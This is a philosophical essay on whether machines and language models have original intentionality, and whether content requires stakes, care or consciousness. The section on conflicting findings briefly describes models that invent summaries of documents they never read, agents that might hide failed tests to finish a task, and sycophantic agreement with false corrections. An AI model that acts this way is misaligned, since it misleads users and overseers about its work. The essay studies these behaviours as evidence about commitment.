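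The proposal relies on a distinction between two ways of reporting a belief. A *de dicto* report, such as "the robot believes there is a charger in aisle 4," describes how the robot takes things to be. A *de re* report identifies the actual thing the belief is about, as in "the robot believes of the white bin in aisle 4 that it is a charger." An account of original intentionality has to explain both, as well as how the machine can defer to the actual thing when its belief about that thing is wrong.

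The proposal explains the *de dicto* part with the idea that one thing can count as another under a rule. Pushing a piece of wood counts as moving a rook because of the rules of chess. Similarly, a change inside a machine could count as judging that there is a charger ahead because of the rules connecting that change to the machine's other states. In an ordinary program, a programmer supplies the rules, but the self-legislating machine constructs rules that make sense of its inputs and then runs them as its own program.

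Suppose the warehouse robot has docked at four tall white objects. The two with a lit lamp supplied current, and the two without a lamp didn't. The engineers' rule, that tall white objects are chargers, doesn't fit these results, so the robot writes a new rule that also requires a lamp. If it later marks an object without a lamp as a charger, the marker is wrong by a rule that nobody gave the robot. A robot that merely conformed would keep applying the engineers' rule, however badly it fitted.

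But something has to guide the robot in writing rules. If the engineers require the rules to be consistent and to fit the readings, the robot's most basic standards are still the engineers'. If nothing guides it, the robot could adopt the rule that everything is a charger, or change its rules whenever they became inconvenient, and the rules would not bind it to anything. Kant's readers know this as the paradox of self-legislation. One response is that agents don't have to make their laws from nothing, as long as they can make them their own. People can come to hold themselves to arithmetic, for example, without having invented it. This response is sensible, but it leaves unexplained what making a law one's own consists in.

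The *de re* part draws on Robert Brandom's reading of Hegel. Kant's agent binds its judgments together at one time, whereas Hegel's account extends over a history. The central notion is *recollection*, which means looking back over earlier judgments and reconstructing them as a series of attempts to get the same thing right. A common-law judge does something similar when deciding a new case. The judge finds a principle in the old cases, treats some earlier decisions as mistakes about that principle, and leaves a ruling that later judges may treat in the same way.

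The robot might look back and find that it had first looked for white objects and then for lamps, and that both were attempts to keep track of things that supply current. In that case, its marker in aisle 4 was always a mistake about that bin, even though it satisfied the robot's rule at the time. This could help answer the largest objection to Haugeland, that on his view people whose standards fail altogether turn out not to have been talking about anything. If physicists can reconstruct what Aristotle wrote as an early attempt to understand falling stones, then he was wrong about falling stones.

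It is easy, however, to tell a story in which every change was progress. After a fault in its contacts, the robot could equally recollect that it had been looking for lamps all along and that current was a distraction. Later readings may contradict this story, but they count against it only if the robot gives them authority over it. The account was meant to explain that deference, so recollection seems to describe how a deferential agent corrects itself more than it explains why the agent defers.

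### Keeping to a norm as conditions change

Another proposal avoids the question of what goes on inside the machine. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) distinguishes conforming to a norm from adhering to it. Conformity is neither necessary nor sufficient for commitment, because committed people break their own norms and try to do better, and a system may do the right thing only while doing it is easy.

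The account starts from the idea that a system's best strategy for a given goal depends on its environment and its own constraints, such as memory or energy. The best way of choosing chess moves for a program that looks five moves ahead may be a poor one for a program that looks fifty ahead. Someone can therefore change a system's constraints and see whether it adapts its strategy. If it still does as well as its new constraints allow, it has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a *meta-reflective capacity* for that goal. The account holds that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity.

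Most systems can hold themselves to a standard only within limits, and those limits give a measure of how committed they are. A vegan who eats meat only when starving is more committed than one who also eats it to avoid offending a host, because the second gives way in every situation where the first does, and in others too. A third vegan, who eats meat only to avoid offending a host, cannot be ranked against the first.

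The method can distinguish between people who behave alike. Suppose two vegans on a desert island both eat meat. One thinks this is wrong but lacks the willpower to abstain, while the other thinks veganism allows eating meat to survive. Increasing their determination might stop the first from eating meat, but would make no difference to the second.

This requires more than mere conformity, and experimenters can test for it without first deciding whether a machine has beliefs. It also applies very widely. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster that fetched bread, and ordered more online when the box was empty, would be committed to making toast. Even a stream that flows around obstacles might have a very weak commitment to flowing downhill.

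The harder problem for aboutness is that the experimenter chooses the goal. Suppose the robot keeps its markers accurate in dim light, on a low battery and after a false message from a user. It has kept to the goal "mark the chargers", but if every source of current in the building is a charger, it has kept equally well to "mark the sources of current". The disjunction problem now arises for the robot's goals instead of its states. Fleig-Goldstein suggests that the tests could help identify what a system believes, if having a belief is a kind of commitment, for instance to accepting what follows from it. Testing what the robot infers would narrow down the possible goals, but as with Haugeland's network of standards, it is doubtful that only one would remain.

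The account also differs from Haugeland's on when to give up a standard. For Fleig-Goldstein, an absolute commitment is one that no pressure can defeat. An observer who kept blaming bad eyesight whenever a deer seemed to become a cow would be absolutely committed to the standard that deer don't become cows, but Haugeland would say that this person had stopped finding anything out. Fleig-Goldstein could answer that the goal is accuracy, and that dropping a bad standard is just a change of strategy. This answer works for ordinary revisions, but authentic responsibility may mean giving up the goal itself, which cannot count as a success under a test that holds the goal fixed.

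### Verdicts on language models

Haugeland's followers have mostly concluded that language models fall short. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, returns to a 1979 essay in which Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". The essay was about symbolic programs, which could not handle ordinary language. Lemelin grants that language models can, but thinks the criticism applies even more to them.

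Haugeland described several ways in which understanding depends on a whole, one of which concerns patterns of behaviour. To show that an unfamiliar device plays chess, it is enough to identify its inputs and outputs, say which moves they stand for, and let a sceptic play against it. Lemelin notes that a language model can pass the equivalent test in conversation, but he argues that caring and taking responsibility change what all of an agent's other abilities are. He calls this view transformative, and connects caring with Heidegger's account of time and human finitude. He rejects the additive view, on which the different kinds of whole are benchmarks to reach one after another until they add up to understanding, whether what gets added is more data, another module or some special ingredient.

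Even if Lemelin is right about the result, gradual additions might still produce it. Infants show no sign of taking responsibility for anything, but through years of small changes they become people who do. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) draws on the same sources but is more hopeful, suggesting that engineers might eventually make computers give a damn by getting models to take account of finitude, time and a complex world.

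Jacob Browning draws on Kant to reach a similar conclusion in the article "Intentionality All-Stars Redux". In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*, Browning says that to know what it is talking about, a speaker must be competent with logic, pursue goals rationally, grasp an objective world, and have a unified self.

Some of Browning's evidence on the first three is dated. His favourite example, from a 2022 paper, is a model that, when asked how to get a couch onto a roof without stairs or a pulley, suggested inflating it. He also says that language models fail at even simple games, but current models do much better.

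The argument about the self depends less on scores. A person wakes up bound by yesterday's promises, and making a claim commits the speaker to living as if it were true. Browning's example is a model that promises to remind someone of something in a week. The system won't keep the promise unless it stores a note, and if it does store one, he credits the programmer. But people also rely on calendars, and someone who needs a notebook to keep appointments still keeps them. A better test would be what the system does when it finds that it can't keep the promise. Browning himself expects that some kind of AI will eventually have a mind, so his verdict applies only to language models.

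*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, which follows Searle more than Haugeland, argues that a model's random draw of a word is not a choice the model endorses. At each step a model computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and the system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question may get different answers. The paper's claim is correct but settles little, because the system can also be set to take the most probable word every time. Doing so removes the randomness without making the model any more or less committed, just as a very predictable person can be committed to a promise.

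The paper also holds that commitment requires intrinsic intentionality. If the two develop together, as Haugeland thought, the absence of one can't independently prove the absence of the other.

### What agents do when findings conflict

When two findings conflict, an agent can check again, revise one of them, abandon what it was doing, or hide the conflict. Any of these responses may come from a commitment to getting things right, or from something that only resembles it.

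Fleig-Goldstein compares two older language models, GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-3 would answer 6 when asked for 3 + 3, but if the user then said the answer was 7, it would often agree and apologise. GPT-4 kept to 6. Fleig-Goldstein takes this as evidence of a limited but genuine commitment to rational norms, because GPT-4 gave the right answer even though the false correction made that harder.

Image generators provided the opposite case. When asked for a room with no elephant, many produced an image with an elephant, and when users pointed this out, some produced an apology and another image with an elephant. Newer generators handle this better. These examples are single exchanges with no success rates, so they show how models can respond to a conflict but not how often they respond that way.

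Resisting a false correction is also weak evidence by itself, because a system that ignored all corrections would resist every false one. The same user would also have to offer true corrections, just as politely and confidently. The other responses need similar controls.

| Response | How it could be mere imitation | What would be better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checks again | Its instructions say to check everything twice | It picks a check that could show which finding is wrong |
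| Revises a finding | It agrees with whoever spoke last | It accepts true corrections and resists false ones |
| Abandons a plan | Continuing has become slow or expensive | It stops when the evidence gets worse, even if continuing is cheap |

Apologies do not belong in the table. According to Fleig-Goldstein, a model may reply "That's an excellent observation" when someone has just found a serious mistake it made, and engineers could train it to apologise every time instead. Neither reply shows whether the model will make the same mistake again.

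Concealment is harder to interpret. Browning mentions models that cannot open a document but report having read it and make up a summary. Such a model may be producing the text that usually follows a request for a summary, without registering that anything is missing. If an agent instead reports a failed test truthfully when nobody will act on the report, but hides it when the report would end its task, its behaviour depends on the failure, so it has registered the conflict in at least a minimal sense. This would be better evidence of detection than the invented summary, but it would count against a commitment to accuracy. On Fleig-Goldstein's account, it might show a commitment to something else, such as finishing the task.

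Engineers can train a model to do everything in the right-hand column, just as people learn to check their work, often because somebody rewarded them for it. Some would say that training makes the model's behaviour imitation too, but it matters more whether the behaviour extends to conflicts unlike those in training and continues without reward.

The closest behavioural test of Haugeland's full requirement would use a standard that the machine had written itself and relied on for a long time. Suppose the warehouse robot has spent a year building its map on the rule about lamps. The company then installs a new kind of charger without lamps, and the robot's plans still succeed often enough to satisfy its owner. A robot that was only doing its job would patch the map at each new charger. If the robot instead reconsidered the whole map and stopped sorting objects by their lamps, it would be giving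 up a year's work that still served its purpose, much as Copernicus gave up an astronomy that still made good predictions. Haugeland would want to know whether the loss mattered to the robot. He would then have to say what the robot lacks that was part of Copernicus's caring about the heavens, beyond what Copernicus was prepared to do and give up.

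## Whether there can be content with nothing at stake

Copernicus had an astronomy to give up. Most thoughts put nothing of the thinker's at risk, yet they seem to be about the world just as much as his were. Whether such thoughts are counterexamples depends on how strong a requirement they have to meet:

- in the each-state version, the agent must stand to lose or gain by whether that very state is right;
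- in the each-kind version, a harmless state can be about something as long as other states of its kind have stakes;
- in the whole-agent version, the agent only has to have something to lose or gain by being right or wrong about some things.

### Errors that cost nothing

Ana guesses that the digit in the 10^100th decimal place of pi is a 7. No known method could calculate that digit. If it is a 3, she is wrong but loses nothing. She also loses nothing if she is wrong in believing that it was raining exactly 70 million years ago on what is now her street.

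These thoughts defeat the each-state version, even if a defender replies that Ana could bet on the digit and so have something to lose. A bet can attach a loss to any thought, and Ana has to understand what she is betting on before she places it. So the bet can't be what makes her guess a guess about pi.

Idle fancy doesn't even involve an error. Kiverstein and Rietveld describe people talking playfully about the brother of their friend Christian, who has no brother. They aren't wrong about anything, so they can't lose anything by being wrong, but they are still talking about a brother and not a sister. Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, call a representation "detached" if it doesn't have to be prompted by the present situation, and they count fantasies about things that never existed as clear examples. A monkey can imagine missing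 a branch without falling, and they think detached representations evolved partly because they let an animal try out an action in its head instead of by dangerous trial and error.

The each-kind version can allow for Ana's guess, since other beliefs about numbers cost her money when they are wrong. But this depends on how we sort thoughts into kinds, because no belief about digits of pi that nobody can calculate has ever harmed anyone. If a defender chooses the broader kind just because it contains some harmful errors, nothing could refute the version. It would be better to sort thoughts by the concepts they involve. Ana's guess involves the concept of seven, which she also uses when she counts her change. This fits the argument from error, which required only that the components of thoughts could be misused.

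### The indifferent and the protected

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that language models have beliefs, desires and plans. They propose that before philosophers use any requirement for having a mind to rule out machines, they should check that it doesn't also rule out some human beings.

Suppose a man, after years of depression, no longer minds whether he eats, whether people believe him or whether he is right. A nurse asks if the window is open. He glances at it and says yes, although it is shut. It would be strange to deny that he has a false belief about the window. The case counts against Haugeland and Smith's requirement that an agent care. It counts less against requiring that the agent have something to lose, because the man can still starve. Haugeland's defenders could reply that the man cared in the past, or that he takes part in practices other people care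 about, but either reply concedes that he doesn't have to care now.

It is harder to imagine a person who has nothing to lose. In *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, Anderson (2012) imagines kidnapping a neighbour called Sally and taking her to an alien planet. Her senses fail so systematically there that she believes she is at home raising flowers, when she is actually mining a valuable chemical. She might not notice anything wrong for 50 years. But Sally does lose something, because she wants to raise flowers and isn't raising any.

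Shielding someone completely from the effects of their mistakes would mean protecting their aims as well. Suppose a rich man's staff make sure that whenever he is wrong, things go as well for him as if he had been right. When he picks death caps, thinking they are field mushrooms, the cook secretly swaps them for field mushrooms. He is wrong about what he picked, but neither this mistake nor any other ever leaves him worse off. Taken literally, even the whole-agent version implies that none of his thoughts are about anything. To avoid this, its defenders have to count what he would lose if the staff left, which is reasonable, since death caps would poison him like anyone else.

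The whole-agent version then excludes only things that could not lose anything even without protection. A printed map is one, and the toy language model that confused bins with chargers may be another. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a generous reader might not want to exclude ghosts, angels and gods. If an angel that wants nothing and cannot be harmed watched a battle and counted 900 soldiers where there were 1,000, many people would say that it had miscounted. Someone who thinks content requires stakes can answer that we are attributing our own kind of thoughts to the angel without having shown that anything so unlike us could have them.

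| Case | Each state must have stakes | Each kind must | The agent must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's guess about pi | Defeated | Survives if shared concepts make a kind | Survives |
| The man who has stopped caring | Defeated | Defeated only if he must care now | Defeated only if he must care now |
| The rich man with the careful staff | Defeated | Survives only if unprotected losses count | Survives only if unprotected losses count |
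| The angel | Defeated | Defeated, if angels are possible | Defeated, if angels are possible |

The whole-agent version of the stakes requirement is the hardest to refute, but it explains the least. The best reason for requiring stakes was that a loss might determine what a state means. Ana could starve, but that doesn't make her guess about pi rather than some other number. Stakes might still fix the content of a few simple states from which people build the rest, but then most of the explanation has to come from an account of how people build them.

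### Animals and infants

Animals have a great deal to lose, so they are a test of Haugeland's demand for commitment. Kiverstein and Rietveld quote his view that animals and robots have only "ersatz" intentionality, whose norms are always "conferred from the outside". Haugeland compares this to the heart, which has the purpose of pumping blood but does not have purposes as a person does. Kiverstein and Rietveld think he sets the benchmark too high. Hurley takes an intermediate position in *Making sense of animals*, arguing that an animal can make mistakes and have its own reasons for acting, tied to particular contexts such as social ones, even though it lacks full conceptual abilities.

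Brinck and Gärdenfors define an animal's mistakes by their consequences. When a bird sees an object as food, its brain adds something to the information from its senses, and the bird has made a mistake if what it then does turns out to be to its disadvantage. This ties error too closely to disadvantage. A chicken that takes a paper kite for a hawk might run under a hedge and find a heap of grubs there. It would be better off for having run, even though it was wrong to take the kite for a hawk.

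Haugeland's account seems to exclude infants too, because they cannot take responsibility for a standard. Yet a one-year-old who looks for a ball under the wrong cushion appears to be wrong about where the ball is. Infants are also the closest real-life case to the rich man, since adults protect them from most of their mistakes. Haugeland could say that the infant is on the way to having beliefs, as a toddler who pushes rooks around a board is on the way to playing chess. But the two cases differ, because the infant's search already succeeds or fails, while the toddler's pushes are not yet right or wrong moves.

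### Directedness without truth

One way to explain how animals' responses are directed at things, without giving animals beliefs, is to distinguish two levels of intentionality. Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, argue that philosophers should stop assuming that intentionality always involves content, meaning something that can be true or false. At the basic level, a creature is directed at certain things because its ancestors' history shaped it to respond to them. A frog snaps at flies, and also at other small dark things that move. Since its response has no content, nobody has to decide whether it means "fly" or "small dark thing". Content comes later, with social practices and above all with language.

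The proposal is meant to remove a circularity from social accounts of content, which hold that people acquire content by learning social practices. Learning a practice requires intelligence, and intelligence seems to require intentionality. If all intentionality had content, nobody could learn the practices that are supposed to provide it. If there is a basic kind of intentionality without content, an infant can enter the practices before it has any beliefs. Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, add that biological functions can explain why a response counts as going well or badly, but not why a thought counts as true. They hold that truth requires creatures to hold themselves to standards beyond themselves, as language users do.

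On this view, stakes matter mainly at the basic level. The frog's ancestors had to eat, and that helps explain what the frog is directed at. Ana's guess gets its content from the practice of arithmetic, so it needs no stakes of its own. The view handles harmless thoughts well, but it leaves open whether something that never had basic directedness, such as a language model, could join practices like arithmetic.

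Kiverstein and Rietveld doubt that human activity divides in this way. A builder who calls for a slab and sets it in place is using words and handling stone in a single activity, and talking is as much a skill as bricklaying. They prefer to speak of one skilled intentionality that takes different forms in different ways of life. Questions of truth matter in human life but not in a rabbit's. They also object that set responses are easy to come by, since thermostats and guided missiles have them. In a related comment on Hutto and Myin's summary of their book, the philosopher Carl Sachs worries that if the levels are too far apart, it becomes a mystery how they work together. He contrasts chessboxing, in which players alternate between chess and boxing, with seeing that a cup is on the table, which involves no such switching.

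The objections show that the levels have to interact in people, but not that they are the same. A fencer uses footwork and knowledge of the rules in the same bout, but could have either without the other. Animals are a more serious problem. Scrub jays hide food that rots, such as worms, and food that keeps, and when they come back they take account of what they hid and how long ago. A jay that digs for worms someone has removed seems to be wrong about where they are, though it has no language. Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being Clear on Content*, accordingly argues for states that have content but fall short of beliefs and desires.

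### Theories that do without stakes

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), examine five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. An internal state may have to:

- carry information about the world;
- help cause what the system does;
- take part in recognisable reasoning;
- share the structure of what it represents;
- result from selection or something like it.

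None of these mentions loss, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all five. In Othello-GPT, for instance, probes identified whether a square was black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played equally well in games that began with an opening move missing from its training.

The theories behind these conditions, often called tracking theories, explain the Othello board well without appealing to stakes. They do less well with Ana's guess about the distant digit of pi, which carries no information about the digit and was not caused by it. A tracking theorist has to explain such thoughts as built out of simpler ones, just as a defender of stakes does. Ana's guess therefore counts against the view that every state needs stakes to have content, but it doesn't favour tracking theories.

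Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. Veit (2022), in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, repeats Haugeland's complaint that this view ascribes beliefs and desires to too many systems. One could say that a mousetrap wants to kill a mouse and believes that a mouse is within reach and that snapping will kill it. Dennett would reply that there is no sharp line between literal and metaphorical cases.

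Interpretationism is also less free of stakes than it looks, because interpreters ascribe beliefs and desires together. To believe there is a charger in aisle 4 is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if there were a charger there. Anything with desires can fail to satisfy them, and if that counts as losing something, interpretationism implies the whole-agent version.

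Veit recommends taking seriously a more drastic view, on which nothing has content, including human thoughts and sentences. Scientists could still talk about representations in the brain, but they would mean only that brain states correlate with things or resemble them. If this view is right, there is no original intentionality for stakes to explain. But it also implies that the rich man was not mistaken about the mushrooms, which few people will accept.

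### The game of lacks

Cappelen and Dever think that most arguments against machine minds follow a pattern they call the "Game of Lacks". Someone names a condition for having a mental feature, points out that language models don't meet it, and concludes that they lack the feature. Butlin and Viebahn, for example, argue that a speaker can make assertions only if others can sanction it, that a sanction must be bad for whoever receives it, and that nothing is good or bad for a language model.

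One reply is that content doesn't require what artificial agents are said to lack. The best evidence for this would be a human being who lacks the same thing and whose states still have content. The man who has stopped caring is evidence of this kind that content doesn't require care. But no human being has nothing at all to lose, since even the rich man has a body that death caps could poison. The reply therefore works against the claims that content requires care and that every state with content must have something at stake, but it doesn't defeat the claim that the agent as a whole must have something to lose.

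They also reply that even if beliefs require stakes, ChatGPT may have something at stake. They say that ChatGPT wants to answer questions, and that people can thwart this want by asking vague questions or training it on false information. By default, they argue, we should assume that this makes its "life" go less well. They are also willing to infer stakes from beliefs. Detectives who have a signed confession from Smith, and who know that the murderer must have owned a gun, should conclude that Smith owned a gun. Similarly, if ChatGPT clearly has beliefs, and beliefs require stakes, then ChatGPT has stakes.

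The reasoning is valid, but it depends on having evidence as strong as a confession. For Cappelen and Dever, that evidence is that anyone can observe ChatGPT understanding and answering questions. A sceptic will say that people observe only the answers, and that the dispute is about how to explain them. Cappelen and Dever are right that the sceptic then needs an argument too, and can't treat the absence of stakes as obvious.

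They use the same method on derived intentionality. Alex can think that quarks come in three colours only because she learned words that already had that meaning. If getting their meaning from an outside source disqualified a model's states, it would disqualify hers as well. Like Dennett's dilemma, this answers the objection about origins, but it doesn't show that something with nothing at stake can think, because Alex has a lot at stake.

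### Whether language models believe and want

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They find strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. Their best evidence for beliefs and desires comes from coding agents, which break a large task into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails. A natural explanation is that the agent has beliefs about the code and a goal it is trying to achieve.

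Against this, they point out that the agent's goals come from a user's instructions. They also say that agents start each session with no memory of the last, and that training leaves agents with competing tendencies. They worry most that a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour so much that it is hard to see any single goal behind it.

The objection that the agent's goals are borrowed is the weakest of these, for the reasons that applied to the sleeper's robot. Lack of memory is not decisive either, because a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs, and an agent that keeps a file of notes does not start from nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies to the objection that the agent's goals are unstable. Each session might be a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a single goal, such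 as pleasing the user, might explain all the different outputs, which would then not always express what the model believes.

The two replies imply very different stakes. If each session is a separate agent, whatever it has to lose lasts only as long as the conversation. A session that blunders its queen in a chess game has failed by the standard of its own goal, but once the session ends, no agent remains to be worse off. A lasting goal of pleasing users would give the model more to lose, but its errors about the world would matter only when they displeased someone, so telling a user a comforting falsehood would count as a success.

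### Whether consequences must be felt

Many people would say the chess session has lost nothing, because nothing in it cares what happens. Perhaps consequences count only if the agent can feel them.

Anderson argues for something close to this with a robot called Robby. John builds Robby to find a medicinal compound on a distant planet. When the compound's price collapses, he moves Robby to another planet, where by luck its medicine detector responds to a valuable solvent instead, so Robby announces medicine wherever there is solvent. John corrects this with two cheap translators. One changes "medicine" to "solvent" in Robby's speech, and the other changes "solvent" back to "medicine" in what its microphones pick up. Robby still produces the sentence "I want to extract the medicine" internally, but everyone else hears that it wants the solvent.

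Anderson thinks that Robby's causes and functions don't settle whether the translators are part of Robby, which he calls the composition problem. If they are, Robby seems to want the solvent, but if they are outside devices, Robby wants medicine and John is falsifying its reports. Sally's kidnapper could put the same kind of translators in her brain and claim that she now wants to mine chemicals. Anderson finds this absurd because Sally's interests count morally, and her thoughts have to be understood in light of that. He bases her moral status on conscious experience because he cannot conceive of anything else that has value in itself. Robby is assumed to have no experiences, so on Anderson's view it means only what John finds it useful for Robby to mean.

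Suppose he is right, and two robots run the same risks, suffer the same damage and correct the same mistakes, but only one of them feels anything. If only that robot's states are about the medicine, the losses cannot explain why, because both robots have them. Consciousness, rather than the consequences of error, would then explain why its states have content.

Sally's case supports the same conclusion. For 50 years she feels no ill effects of her mistake, but her thoughts are about flowers from the first day. If feeling makes them about flowers, it must be her experience of seeming to tend flowers rather than any experience of being wrong. This is a form of phenomenal intentionality, the view that aboutness depends on consciousness. On that view, standards, needs and training matter only if they help to make a creature conscious.

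Stakes might still matter to content if all experience had to be pleasant or unpleasant. Anderson wonders whether a conscious creature could have entirely neutral experience, and suggests that such experience would not be enough to determine what the creature's thoughts were about. But a neutral creature that saw a white bin as a charger would seem just as wrong as one that felt bad when it discovered the mistake.

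Moral status also seems unlikely to give Sally's thoughts their content. When she discovers the truth, she is outraged because she thought she was raising plants. Her outrage is a good reason not to reinterpret her, but she can feel it only if her thoughts were already about plants.

A bacterium presumably feels nothing as it runs out of energy in the false sugar. Anyone who thinks it is still wrong about its surroundings can't deny that the chess session is wrong about the board just on the grounds that the session feels nothing. They need another reason, such as that the bacterium, unlike the session, has to keep finding food to stay alive.
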